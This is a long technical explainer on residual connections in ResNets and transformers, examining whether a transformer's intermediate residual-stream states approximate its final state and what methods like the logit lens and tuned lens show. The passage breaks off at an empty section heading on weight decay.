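# Residual connections and when a transformer's intermediate states approximate its final state

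## Residual connections and the origin of the approximation view

A residual connection in a neural network adds a layer's input to its output, so the layer computes a change to the vector it receives. Image-recognition researchers made residual connections standard in 2015 to train very deep networks. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, have them in every layer. A transformer therefore carries one vector for each word or word-piece of a text from the first layer to the last, and every layer adds something to it. The model computes its prediction from only the last version of that vector.

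Researchers who want to know what a model has computed partway through often look at its intermediate states. Many treat these as successive approximations of the final state, and put them through the model's output stage early to see what the prediction would have been at that point. They do this to study how a prediction forms, and to save computing time by stopping before the last layer. They usually justify this view by citing the residual connection, but the people who popularised it were solving a different problem and did not claim that intermediate states approximate the final one.

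### Why deeper networks trained worse

A plain neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of learned weights and applies a nonlinear function, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the error on a set of examples. By 2015 the leading image classifiers had between sixteen and thirty layers, and the obvious next step was to add more.

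In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, Kaiming He and colleagues trained plain networks of 20 and 56 layers on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes (50,000 for training, 10,000 for testing). The 56-layer network made more errors on both the test images and the training images. The higher training error was surprising because it pointed to a more basic problem than overfitting, in which a network learns its training examples too closely and does badly only on new images.

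Inserting 36 layers that copy their input would turn the trained 20-layer network into a 56-layer one with exactly the same training error. So a 56-layer solution as good as the 20-layer one exists, but training did not reach it. He et al. called this the degradation problem. They saw it again on ImageNet, a much larger dataset with 1,000 classes, where they checked two simple explanations. The gradients, which determine how each weight is adjusted, had not vanished, and training for three times as long did not solve the problem. They conjectured that deep plain networks converge extremely slowly, and left the cause open.

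Their remedy was to change what the layers have to learn. Suppose H(x) is the function that a short stack of layers ought to compute from its input x. Let the layers compute F(x) = H(x) − x instead, and add x back afterwards:

y = F(x) + x

In the basic version, F consists of two weight layers with a ReLU between them, and a second ReLU follows the addition. Both forms can in principle approximate the same functions, so the argument is only about how hard those functions are to learn in each form. To make a plain stack copy its input, training must find weights that reproduce the input through a nonlinearity, whereas in a residual block it only has to push the weights towards zero. He et al. conceded that copying is unlikely to be optimal for a real layer. They hypothesized that if the best function is closer to copying than to outputting zero, training will find the correction more easily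 than the whole function from scratch.

The ImageNet results bore them out. The figures are percentages of validation images for which the network's first guess was wrong, and the residual networks here have no more parameters than the plain ones:

| | 18 layers | 34 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 27.94 | 28.54 |
| Residual network | 27.88 | 25.03 |

Shortcuts made almost no difference to accuracy at 18 layers, though training converged faster. With shortcuts, the 34-layer network was more accurate than the 18-layer one, whereas without them it was less accurate. On CIFAR-10, the residual networks' test error fell from 8.75% at 20 layers to 6.97% at 56 and 6.43% in the best run at 110. A 1,202-layer network also trained without difficulty, reaching a training error below 0.1%, but its test error was 7.93%, which He and colleagues attributed to overfitting.

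If blocks learn corrections, the corrections should be small. To test this, He and colleagues plotted the standard deviation of each convolutional layer's output in their CIFAR-10 networks, before the addition or the ReLU. Residual networks generally had smaller responses than plain ones, and deeper residual networks had smaller responses than shallower ones. They concluded that each layer tends to modify the signal less when there are more layers.

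The measurement compares residual networks with plain networks and with each other, but it does not compare the size of each change with the size of the vector it is added to. It therefore does not show that the vector barely changes as it passes through the network. About half of the plotted layers are the inner layers of two-layer blocks, so their output is not added directly to the vector. A deeper network also takes more steps, so smaller steps do not necessarily produce a smaller total change.

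He and colleagues claimed that residual functions are easier to optimise and that networks built from them gain accuracy from depth. They did not claim that a vector from the middle of the network can replace the final one. In their networks, most intermediate outputs have the wrong width for this. The 34-layer ImageNet network starts with 64 channels on a 56 × 56 grid and ends with 512 channels on a 7 × 7 grid. Its final classifier expects 512 numbers, but thirteen of its sixteen blocks output fewer than 512 channels. Where the width changes, x and F(x) differ in size, so the shortcut either pads x with zeros or multiplies it by a learned matrix. A transformer keeps one width throughout, so its output stage can take any intermediate vector. This is a large part of why the approximation view developed around language models.

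### Highway networks and the clean shortcut

The idea of letting a signal skip layers was already in circulation. Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Highway Networks*, had published a gated version in May 2015, inspired by the gates of the LSTM, an older network for processing sequences. A highway layer computes

y = H(x)·T(x) + x·(1 − T(x))

where T(x) is a vector of learned gate values between 0 and 1, applied entry by entry. A gate near 0 copies that entry of the input, and a gate near 1 replaces it. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, plain networks did well at 10 layers and deteriorated badly with depth, while a 100-layer highway network matched the 10-layer plain one. In the longer paper that followed in July, Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Training Very Deep Networks*, reported that the 100-layer highway network did more than two orders of magnitude better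 than a plain network of similar size.

In highway networks with 50 hidden layers, most of the outputs stayed constant over many layers. In the July paper, most of the change came in roughly the first 15 layers for MNIST and the first 40 for CIFAR-100, a harder image set. This is an early observation of intermediate vectors that resemble later ones. However, it covers only one random training example per dataset, and the gates began training with a bias towards copying.

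The residual block drops the gates, so the shortcut always carries x unchanged. In *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2016) tested whether this matters, using a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10. The test error was 6.61% with the plain shortcut and 8.70% with the best setting of highway-style gates. Halving the signal on every shortcut gave 12.35% when F(x) was halved too, and no usable network when it wasn't. They then removed the ReLU after the addition, the last operation that altered the signal on the main path, by moving normalisation and ReLU to the front of each block. The error fell slightly, to 6.37%.

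The approximation view is based on a formula in this second paper. If the shortcut carries x unchanged and nothing acts on the sum afterwards, any later vector equals any earlier one plus the changes added in between. He et al. used the formula to explain why signals and gradients travel well through deep networks. They also noted that it does not strictly hold across the few blocks that change the vector's width.

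### The parts of a transformer

A transformer language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. An embedding table turns each token into a vector, which is 768 numbers long in the smallest GPT-2. Transformers usually combine this vector with another that marks the token's position in the text.

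A stack of L layers follows, each with an attention sub-layer and a feed-forward sub-layer (Xiong, Yang and colleagues, 2020, *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*). The attention sub-layer moves information between positions. It compares a query vector from one position with key vectors from others, turns the match scores into weights, and returns a weighted mixture of vectors computed at those positions. In models that predict the next token, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The feed-forward sub-layer, also called an MLP, works on each position separately. It multiplies by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. Each sub-layer has its own residual connection.

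Write h_0 for the embedded token and h_l for the vector at the same position after layer l. The next layer computes an update F_l(h_l) and adds it:

h_(l+1) = h_l + F_l(h_l)

Here F_l covers both sub-layers. It also depends, through attention, on the vectors at other positions, but the notation omits this dependence. The running vector at one position is called the residual stream. The vectors h_l before the last layer are its intermediate states, and h_L is its final state.

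Transformers also need normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size. The common form is

LayerNorm(v) = γ(v − μ)/σ + β

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of v, and γ and β are learned. (RMSNorm, a simpler relative, does not subtract the mean.) The operation can go in either of two places. Write S for a sub-layer and h for the vector that reaches it:

- Post-norm: h becomes LayerNorm(h + S(h)).
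- Pre-norm: h becomes h + S(LayerNorm(h)).

The original transformer and BERT, a model trained to fill in masked words, are post-norm, while GPT-2 is pre-norm. Pre-norm models apply one more normalisation after the last layer to control the size of the final output, as *A Survey of Transformers* (2021) explains.

The choice between pre-norm and post-norm began as a question of training stability. Xiong and colleagues showed that in a post-norm transformer the expected gradients near the output are large at the start of training, so the learning rate has to start tiny and rise gradually. On a German-to-English translation task, a post-norm model without this warm-up reached a BLEU score (a measure of overlap with reference translations) of only 8.45, against about 34 with it. Pre-norm models trained well without warm-up. However, *A Survey of Transformers* reports that post-norm usually performs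 better once training has converged.

The placement of LayerNorm also affects how intermediate states can be read. Pre-norm meets the 2016 condition that only addition acts on the residual stream. Post-norm violates it twice in every layer, because each LayerNorm rescales everything accumulated so far. The equation for h_(l+1) above is therefore exact for pre-norm models. For post-norm models, one can still define a layer's update as h_(l+1) - h_l, but this difference includes the effect of the rescaling as well as the sub-layers' outputs.

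The last step turns the final state into a prediction. The unembedding is a matrix W_U with one row per vocabulary token. Multiplying the normalised final state by W_U gives one score per token, its logit. The softmax function then converts the logits z into probabilities: it exponentiates each one and divides by the total, so that token i receives exp(z_i)/Σ_j exp(z_j). In a pre-norm model the whole output stage is thus

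p = softmax(W_U · LayerNorm(h_L))

This expression can be computed with a vector from any layer. Replacing h_L with h_10 still gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, but so would replacing it with a random vector.

### From shortcut to "sequence of approximations"

The name "residual stream" comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic. The paper traces the design back through residual networks to highway networks and LSTMs. It studies transformers with at most two layers and no feed-forward part, and leaves out normalisation for simplicity.

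Elhage and colleagues described the stream as a communication channel. Layers add information to it and later layers read that information, often using separate subspaces (sets of directions in the vector space), so different pieces of information need not interfere. The researchers found that most of the available directions have little to do with either the embedding or the unembedding, which leaves room for passing information between layers. They also saw hints that some neurons and attention heads free up space by subtracting what earlier layers had added. *Talking Heads*, a 2024 study of two language models, supported this picture. It found that layers store features in small subspaces of the stream, from which later layers retrieve them.

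Viewing the residual stream as a channel does not obviously imply that its intermediate states approximate the final one. If layer 5 writes information that layer 9 reads and layer 12 erases, the state in between contains something that the final state lacks, and a reader who takes it as an early version of the output will misread it. Elhage and colleagues use the phrase "iteratively refined" for the stream when they summarise the rationale for the logit lens, a method by the LessWrong writer nostalgebraist that applies the unembedding to earlier stages of the stream. They explained that their own approach starts from a similar observation, but that they do not consider the stream the fundamental object to study and instead follow the separate contributions of heads and neurons.

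In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) then treated the state at every layer as a probability distribution over the vocabulary, obtained using the model's final projection W_U, and each feed-forward output as an additive update to it. The update is additive because the projection is linear. If o is the feed-forward output and x the state before it, then W_U(x + o) = W_U x + W_U o, so the layer changes each token's logit by the corresponding entry of W_U o. This derivation leaves out normalisation, but they reported checking that their findings hold with it included.

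Geva and colleagues' evidence is mainly about what the layers add. A feed-forward output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, thousands per layer. They projected a sample of these vectors onto the vocabulary and asked graduate students to look for themes among each vector's 30 top-scoring tokens. In GPT-2, the annotators could fit 37% of the tokens to some concept, against 16% for random vectors. In a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, the figures were 55.1% and 22.7%. For complete feed-forward outputs in GPT-2, only 11.8% of the top tokens fitted a concept, excluding function words and punctuation. So projecting onto the vocabulary is a meaningful way to examine many of the vectors that make up the updates, but the annotation study did not test whether an intermediate state as a whole resembles the final one.

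A year later, *Jump to Conclusions* (Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues, 2023) stated the approximation view explicitly and tried to improve on it. It described earlier work as viewing a token's hidden representations as "a sequence of approximations of its final representation". It credited this view to the two papers just described (Mor Geva is an author of the second and of *Jump to Conclusions*) and traced its motivation to the additive updates that residual connections produce, citing the 2015 design of He and colleagues. The attribution is fair for the paper on feed-forward layers but a stretch for *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, which relies little on refinement.

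Yom Din and colleagues called reading any layer through the output embeddings a "simplifying assumption". It had proved surprisingly effective for interpreting models and saving computation, but it oversimplifies what the model does and presupposes that all layers operate in the same space. The residual connection guarantees only that the vectors have the same number of dimensions and can be added. Whether a given direction means the same thing at layer 5 as at layer 40 depends on what the layers have learned. Yom Din and colleagues fitted a matrix to map states from one layer to another, and in both GPT-2 and BERT it predicted the later states better than the unchanged earlier states did.

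## What the sum of updates proves and what it leaves open

The case for treating intermediate states as approximations starts from an equation, and the equation is correct. In a pre-norm transformer h_(l+1) = h_l + F_l(h_l), and the next layer adds another update, so h_(l+2) = h_l + F_l(h_l) + F_(l+1)(h_(l+1)). Continuing to the last layer gives

h_L = h_l + F_l(h_l) + F_(l+1)(h_(l+1)) + … + F_(L−1)(h_(L−1))

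In a transformer, as in the 2016 formula of He and colleagues, the final state exactly equals any earlier state plus all the later updates. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) writes each layer's update as an attention output plus a feed-forward output, so the final state of a 12-layer model is exactly the embedded token plus 24 sub-layer outputs.

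*Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) concludes from the residual-stream view that the state at every layer can be projected onto the vocabulary as if it had come out of the last layer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) derives the sum of updates in a section headed "The Residual Stream and Iterative Refinement". But refinement means that later terms correct or sharpen earlier ones, and the sum doesn't show whether they do.

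### An identity that every network satisfies

The derivation uses only the rule that each layer adds an update to its input. It assumes nothing about the size or direction of the updates, or about training, so it also holds for a network with random weights.

Xiong and colleagues showed that in a simplified pre-norm model with random, untrained weights and vectors of d entries, the expected squared length of the state at layer l is between (1 + l/2)d and (1 + 3l/2)d. This is at most 2.5d at layer 1 and at least 25d at layer 48. The layer-48 state is therefore typically at least three times as long as the layer-1 state, and the distance between them is at least two-thirds of the layer-48 state's length. The layer-1 state is thus a poor approximation of the layer-48 state, even though the sum of updates is exact here too.

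In fact the identity holds for any list of vectors of the same width. Take (5, 0), then (−7, 2), then (3, 1). The last vector equals the first plus the two differences, (−12, 2) and (10, −1), although nobody would call (−7, 2) a refinement of anything. A general residual block can produce steps like these, because its update can include the negative of its input. If F(h) = G(h) − h, the block outputs G(h), and nothing of h need survive. (A pre-norm transformer layer sees only the normalised state, so it would have to infer the length of whatever it cancels, and the erasure might be incomplete.)

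With a residual connection, the updates are real quantities that the layers compute, and the earlier state has a coefficient of exactly one in the sum. Kaiming He and colleagues showed that if every shortcut multiplies its input by λ, this coefficient becomes the product of all the λs in between. Ten layers with λ = 0.5 reduce it to less than a thousandth. Post-norm's rescaling has a similar effect. Peri-norm, which *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) describes as recently adopted, normalises both the input and the output of each sub-layer before the addition, so the earlier state's coefficient remains exactly one.

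*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) writes the model's logits as the result of adding the remaining updates to h_l, then normalising and unembedding the sum. Setting those updates to zero gives the logit lens. The paper calls zero a somewhat arbitrary choice, because a network may come to rely on the average of its remaining updates as a constant. For example, if the later layers add roughly (0, 5) to h_l on every prompt, h_l is always far from the final state, but adding (0, 5) to it would remove nearly all of the error.

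*Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* also cites earlier observations that the last layers often barely update the residual stream. This is the right kind of evidence that intermediate states approximate the final state, but it comes from measuring trained models and applies only to the layers where the updates are small.

### Four claims about an intermediate state

Someone who calls h_l an approximation of h_L may mean any of four things, and each needs its own evidence:

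- Close state: h_l lies near h_L as a vector. The distance between them, which is the length of the summed remaining updates, is small compared with the length of h_L.
- Close reading: h_l, passed through the model's own final normalisation and unembedding, gives nearly the same probabilities as h_L.
- Recoverable prediction: some fixed map, fitted for layer l and applied to every prompt alike, turns h_l into nearly the final prediction.
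- Steady improvement: each layer brings the state, or its reading, nearer to the final one than the layer before did.

The KL divergence is the usual measure for comparing two probability distributions. If p is the final distribution and q the early one, it is the sum over all tokens i of p_i · log(p_i/q_i). It is zero when the two agree, and it grows when q gives little probability to tokens that p favours. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats.

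A state can be far from the final one and still give the same reading. If h_l is exactly half of h_L, the distance between them is half the length of h_L. LayerNorm still maps both to the same vector, because it divides by the standard deviation of the entries, which is also half as large for h_l. (Real implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator, which matters only for very short vectors.) States often differ in length in practice. *Peri-LN* (2025) reports that the variance of the states in pre-norm models can grow exponentially with depth once training is under way, while in post-norm models it stays roughly constant. If a state is one tenth as long as the final one, the distance between them is at least nine tenths of the final state's length, but the reading may be the same.

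Two states can also have high cosine similarity and still favour different tokens. Suppose a state's two coordinates are the scores of tokens A and B, with no normalisation. The states (10, 10.5) and (10.5, 10) differ by about 5% of their length and point in almost the same direction, but the first gives token A a probability of 0.38 and the second gives it 0.62. The softmax depends only on the difference between the scores, and most of each vector's length comes from what its two scores have in common. A small enough distance between states does guarantee similar predictions, but how small depends on the unembedding and on how close the leading tokens' scores are.

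A close reading always implies a recoverable prediction, because the output layer is itself a fixed map. The converse is false, as the example below shows. Recoverability also requires a limit on the map, because the model's remaining layers compute the final prediction exactly from the layer-l states at all positions. If the map could be that complex and use all those states, the prediction would be recoverable at every layer. Recoverability is informative when the map takes only h_l at one position as input and has a simple form, such as a matrix and an offset.

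Published work separates these claims under other names. Yom Din and colleagues score the fit between vectors with r², the share of variance that a substitute state accounts for. They score predictions separately, for example by checking whether the substitute's top token matches the model's. In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) use the logit lens rather than a fitted map because they want to measure how close a state is to one from which the answer can be read directly, not what it would become after further processing. In the terms used here, they test for a close reading and do not test for a recoverable prediction.

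The error relative to h_L can fall steadily from layer to layer even if every intermediate state is a poor approximation of h_L. Each earlier layer might reduce the error only slightly, with the last layer removing nearly all of it. A state halfway through might also be close to h_L even if later states move away before returning. The error at the last layer is zero by definition, so it isn't evidence that the error fell steadily or that any intermediate state was close.

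### Two networks with the same output

Consider a model with two tokens in its vocabulary, A and B, whose scores are simply the two coordinates of the state, with no normalisation. On some prompt the final state is (3, 1), so token A gets a probability of e³/(e³ + e¹) = 0.88. Two networks reach this state by different routes:

| | Network one: state | Probability of A | KL from final (nats) | Network two: state | Probability of A | KL from final (nats) |
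|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First intermediate state | (2, 1) | 0.73 | 0.07 | (1, 2) | 0.27 | 0.83 |
| Second intermediate state | (2.5, 1) | 0.82 | 0.01 | (1, 2.5) | 0.18 | 1.16 |
| Final state | (3, 1) | 0.88 | 0 | (3, 1) | 0.88 | 0 |

Network one fits the approximation view. Its states approach the final one, its readings approach 0.88, and its last update is only (0.5, 0). Reading either intermediate state would have given the right token.

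Network two stores A's score in the second coordinate and B's in the first until its last update. That update, (2, −1.5), swaps them back and adds the last half point to A. If the intermediate states are read in the final state's order, with A first, B scores higher in both, and by a wider margin in the second. Their distance from the final state also grows, from 2.24 to 2.5. The sum is still exact: (1, 2.5) + (2, −1.5) = (3, 1).

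Swapping the two coordinates before reading gives 0.73 and then 0.82, the same as in network one. If network two uses the swapped arrangement on every prompt, the same swap always recovers its steadily improving predictions. All the information was in the stream, but in a different arrangement from the one the output layer uses. A researcher who saw only the direct readings might wrongly conclude that the model predicted B until the end.

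The shortcut gives gradients a direct path, but it does not prevent a complete change of coordinates. It adds the identity to the derivative of a later state with respect to an earlier one, which is why, according to He and colleagues, gradients do not vanish. Network two's last layer also has this identity term, but the derivative of its update is the swap minus the identity, so the two terms add up to the swap.

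### When attention has yet to bring in the answer

Sometimes no swap or other map of h_l will help. Suppose two prompts have the same state, (2, 1), at the position where the model makes its prediction, but different states at earlier positions. Later attention layers bring in those differences, and one prompt ends at (3, 1) while the other ends at (1, 3). The final probabilities of A are 0.88 and 0.12. Any fixed map applied to (2, 1) gives both prompts the same probability of A. The best choice is 0.5, which is 0.33 nats from each of the true outputs.

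At layer 0 of every transformer, the state depends only on the token and its position, so "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is" have identical vectors at "is" if the country names have the same number of tokens. After a few layers, exact matches are unlikely. But if the relevant difference between the prompts has had only a small effect on the vector at "is", a simple map from that vector to the final state will be nearly as inaccurate as if the vectors were identical.

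The remaining updates can add information that h_l lacks, because attention also uses states at earlier positions, which the notation F_l(h_l) omits. Curth and colleagues tested when this information arrives. They gave models short stories about chains of family relations that ended in phrases such as "Therefore, Juan is Kenneth's", where the next token has to be the relation. For each story, they changed one relation word to create a second version that the model answered differently. They then ran the second version, replaced the state at one layer and position with the corresponding state from the first, and let the remaining layers run. If the original answer returns, the replacement state contained the information needed to produce it.

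At the last position, a transplant at layer 0 changes nothing, since both versions end in the same token, and a transplant of the final state restores the answer completely. Transplants at the layers between show how much of the story has reached that position. In pretrained models, Curth and colleagues found that integrating information across tokens generally takes more layers when the chain of relations is longer. A layer's state may therefore be sufficient for a two-step story but still lack information needed for a five-step one, and averaging recoverability over many prompts would hide this difference.

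### How the final normalisation ties the updates together

The final state is a plain sum, but the model computes its logits from a normalised version of that sum, and normalisation doesn't act on each term separately. We can see this by adding a third coordinate that neither score uses to the two-token model, then applying RMS scaling, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries.

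The state (3, 1, 0) has a root mean square of √(10/3), or about 1.83. Dividing by this gives scores of 1.64 for A and 0.55 for B, so A gets a probability of about 0.75. If one more layer adds (0, 0, 3), neither token's score changes before normalization, but the root mean square rises to about 2.52. The normalized scores shrink to 1.19 and 0.40, and A's probability falls to 0.69. As the third coordinate grows, A's probability approaches 0.5, but A always remains the model's top choice.

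Language models contain neurons that work this way. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) describes a last-layer neuron with large output weights and almost no direct effect on the logits. When its activation was raised, the LayerNorm scale increased sharply and the output became less certain, but the ranking of the tokens stayed largely the same. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains that in the smallest GPT-2, whose residual stream has 768 directions, these "entropy neurons" write almost exclusively to about a dozen directions that the unembedding maps to nearly zero.

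To test the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues fixed a neuron's activation at its average and measured the change in the model's loss, first letting the final normalisation respond and then holding its scale constant. They did this on 25,600 tokens of web text for six entropy neurons and 100 randomly chosen ones. The two measurements differed substantially for the entropy neurons but not significantly for the random ones. For some entropy neurons, only a small part of the effect remained once the scale was held constant. They found entropy neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B, but studied only neurons in the last layer.

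This coupling complicates attributing a model's output to individual layers. *CoRect* (2026), a method for handling conflicts between what a model has memorised and what its prompt contains, splits the final logits by layer after treating LayerNorm as locally linear or absorbing it into the unembedding. *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models Trained on Synthetic Spatial-Relation Data* (2026) similarly splits the sum of a token embedding and a position embedding, and describes the result as approximate because both embeddings affect the shared standard deviation.

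Dividing every term by the standard deviation from the completed run gives shares that add up, together with LayerNorm's constant offset, to the actual logits. These shares don't give the effect of removing a layer, since that would change the divisor for all the others. Stopping early also changes the divisor, because a reading of h_l uses the standard deviation of h_l, whereas its share of the final logits uses that of h_L. When h_l is half of h_L, its share is half of every logit (leaving out the offset), but its reading reproduces the logits in full. So the logit lens does not show a partial total of the final logits, and the change from one layer's reading to the next combines what the layer added with how it changed the scale.

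### A proof that steady improvement is possible

Wang, Wei and Li (2026), in *Progressive Approximation in Deep Residual Networks*, prove a theorem that seems to support the approximation view. They consider a residual network with layers x_i = x_(i−1) + G_i(x_(i−1)) and a continuous function f that the network should compute. The error after layer i is the greatest distance between f(x_0) and x_i over all permitted inputs x_0. The theorem is that updates G_1, …, G_N exist for which

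ε_1 ≥ ε_2 ≥ … ≥ ε_N ≥ 0

The proof goes layer by layer. After layer i − 1, some error f(x_0) − x_(i−1) remains. By the universal approximation theorem, a sufficiently wide network can approximate any continuous function. Wang and colleagues use this to argue that the next layer can approximate the error and so reduce it. If the layer can't reduce the error, it can add zero and leave the error unchanged.

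The theorem can be proved using only the fact that a layer can add zero. If every layer after the first adds zero, the errors are equal whatever the first layer does, so the inequality holds. Wang and colleagues extend the result to predictions made by applying a single shared matrix to the state at every layer. The same trivial network satisfies that version, and would do so for any shared readout, including one with a final normalisation, because the readout gives the same prediction when the state doesn't change.

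The stronger part of the argument, that every layer can reduce the error as far as one likes, has a gap. It treats the remaining error as a function of x_(i−1), but no such function exists if an earlier layer has mapped two inputs with different targets to the same state. The next layer then cannot correct both. The same problem arises with the two prompts that share h_l, although Wang and colleagues' version for transformers joins the states at all positions into one long vector, so a match at a single position would not cause it. The theorem still holds, because a layer that cannot correct both errors can still add zero.

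Even where the inequality holds, the error may not fall on every input. The error is a worst case over inputs, so one input's error can go from 5 to 4 while another's goes from 1 to 3, and the sequence still counts as improving. The chain also starts at layer 1, so the theorem doesn't compare the first layer's output with the original input. And the errors are distances from f, the correct answer, whereas the approximation view is about distance from the network's own final state. If the target is (0, 0), a network can step from (1, 0) to (−1, 0) with the same error both times, though the two states are 2 apart. The distance between h_l and h_L can't exceed the sum of their errors, so closeness to the target implies closeness to the final state only when both errors are small.

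Most importantly, the theorem is about which networks exist, and training may not find them. Ordinary end-to-end training adjusts all the layers together to reduce a loss computed from the final output alone. Networks one and two have the same final state and therefore the same loss, so the loss does not favour the first. Network two needs a much larger last update, and a training procedure that favours small weights might avoid it, but that is a conjecture about training and does not follow from the sum.

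Wang and colleagues write that intermediate errors receive no direct supervision and may rise and fall from layer to layer. An early layer may increase the error if that makes later corrections easier, some updates may be redundant, and the error may fall only after earlier layers have done enough preparatory work. When they trained six-layer residual networks end to end to fit mathematical surfaces, the error did fluctuate between layers. To address this, they change the training so that every layer has to predict the target.

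## Reading an intermediate state with the model's own output layer

The simplest way to test for a close reading is to make one. The logit lens takes the state h_l at some position, applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding to it, and turns the scores into probabilities:

q_l = softmax(W_U · LayerNorm(h_l))

Applying the model's output layer to an intermediate state gives the distribution the model would output if every remaining update were zero. A 48-layer model gives 48 such distributions at each position, and the last is the model's actual output p. The researcher compares each earlier one with p. The method has no parameters to fit, so anyone with the weights can use it after a single run of the model.

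Published versions of the lens differ in how they normalise. *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020), the post that introduced the method, rescales each state but leaves out the learned parameters γ and β. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, writes the lens as W_U h_l, with no normalisation. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (Hu, 2026) applies the complete final normalisation, as in the formula above. Leaving out the division by the vector's size changes the tokens' probabilities but not their order. The scores of a short state vector then lie close together, so its reading looks less certain than it should. Leaving out γ can also change the order, because γ stretches some coordinates more than others.

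### Top token, rank and KL divergence

Researchers usually compare a reading with the final output by checking whether the two have the same top token, looking up the rank the reading gives the final top token, or computing the KL divergence between the two distributions. These measures can disagree badly. Suppose the final probabilities of tokens A, B and C are 0.41, 0.40 and 0.19. An early reading of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 has the same top token, but its KL divergence from the final output is 1.68 nats. A reading of 0.40, 0.41 and 0.19 has a different top token, but its divergence is below 0.001 nats.

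The top token at an intermediate layer also doesn't show whether it will stay on top in later layers. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where philosophy students tried the lens on Llama-3.1-8B. One student entered the list "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:" and found "steward" ranked highly in several intermediate layers. At the final layer, the top token was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". Someone who looked only at one of those intermediate layers might have reported a gender stereotype that the model's output did not contain.

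The rank of the final token is a less strict measure than whether that token comes first. If it ranks third out of 50,257, the reading clearly contains some information about the final prediction, even though a check of the top token would count it as a miss. But rank describes only one token and doesn't measure probability. The second-ranked token may have a probability of 0.4, or of 0.0001 if the top token has nearly all the probability.

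KL divergence uses the whole distribution, but it is a single number, so it can't distinguish a reading that favours the wrong tokens from one that favours the right tokens with too little confidence. One token can also dominate the total. If the final output gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the reading gives it e^(−60), that token alone contributes about 30 nats.

The divergence also depends on which distribution is the reference. If the final probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12 and the reading gives 0.5 and 0.5, the divergence is 0.33 nats with the final output as the reference and 0.43 with the reading as the reference. Belrose and colleagues use the final output, which penalises a reading for giving too little probability to tokens that are likely in the final output. Hu uses the reading, which penalises it for giving too much probability to tokens that are unlikely in the final output,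 and includes only the 256 most likely tokens from each distribution. Curves from the two papers therefore can't be compared directly.

### What the lens showed in GPT-2

The 2020 post that gave the logit lens its name was about the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers and a residual stream 1,600 numbers wide. A commenter on the post pointed out that a paper on BERT had introduced essentially the same technique a few months earlier.

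nostalgebraist ran the model on the abstract of the GPT-3 paper and printed the top token at every second layer. The very early readings were sometimes nonsense. Then came guesses of the right general kind, such as the right part of speech, and then better ones. After "model with 175", for instance, intermediate layers favoured "million". The correct word was "billion", and the model finally settled on a comma. In most cases the final top token already ranked highly by the middle of the network, even where it did not yet lead, and the divergence from the final output fell fairly smoothly with depth.

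These observations come from heat maps of a few short passages. *Darkness Visible* (2026) measured accuracy over 204,800 tokens, though for a smaller model with 12 layers. The model's final output had the correct next token on top 39.0% of the time. The logit lens had it on top 22.7% of the time after the ninth layer and 8.6% after the sixth, so a reading from halfway through the model was right about a fifth as often as the final output. The lens predicted "Lincoln" after "Abraham" from the first layer on, but in a sentence about the speed of light, the word "second" reached the top only at the last layer.

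The most surprising result in the 2020 post was how much the first layer changed the reading. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its embedding and its unembedding, so reading the embedded token before any layer has acted gives nearly all the probability to the input token. After one layer, the reading already resembled the final output, 47 layers later, more than it resembled the input. nostalgebraist concluded that GPT-2 discards its input immediately and mostly works on predictions from then on.

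An addendum withdrew part of this. Commenters had pointed out that KL divergence is not a distance, so a large drop followed by a gradual decline doesn't mean that the distribution moved far at first and then slowly along a path. Going through an intermediate point can never shorten a true distance, but it can reduce the total KL divergence. Suppose there are only two tokens, and the first has a probability of 0.5 in one distribution, 0.25 in a second and 0.1 in a third. The divergence from the first distribution to the third is 0.51 nats, but the divergences from the first to the second and from the second to the third are 0.14 and 0.09 nats, which add up to less than half as much.

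With the input as the reference instead of the output, the jump after the first layer remained but was far smaller. The input token often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands, which is high for a vocabulary of 50,257, so the model discarded the input less thoroughly than the first plots had suggested. The early values in those plots were very large mainly because decoding the input token's embedding with the output layer gives near-zero probability to every other token.

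One example in the post didn't follow the pattern of early guesses and gradual refinement. The prompt began by explaining that "plasma" can refer to a state of matter, and ended with "Other times, when people say plasma". The second "plasma" should be easy to predict, since "when people say" also came directly before the first. GPT-2 did predict it, but the word ranked poorly until the last few layers.

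The addendum offers a partial explanation. At the position of the first "plasma", later layers still ranked that token unusually high, so attention could fetch it from there near the end. nostalgebraist guessed that early layers preserve rare tokens for this purpose, but noted that "G" and "PT" in the other passage were equally new and not preserved nearly as well. The lens can't show whether the answer reached the last position only late or arrived earlier in a form that the unembedding doesn't pick up. Transplanting states between prompts, as Curth and colleagues did with their family stories, could distinguish the two.

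### Do residual connections and weight decay explain it?

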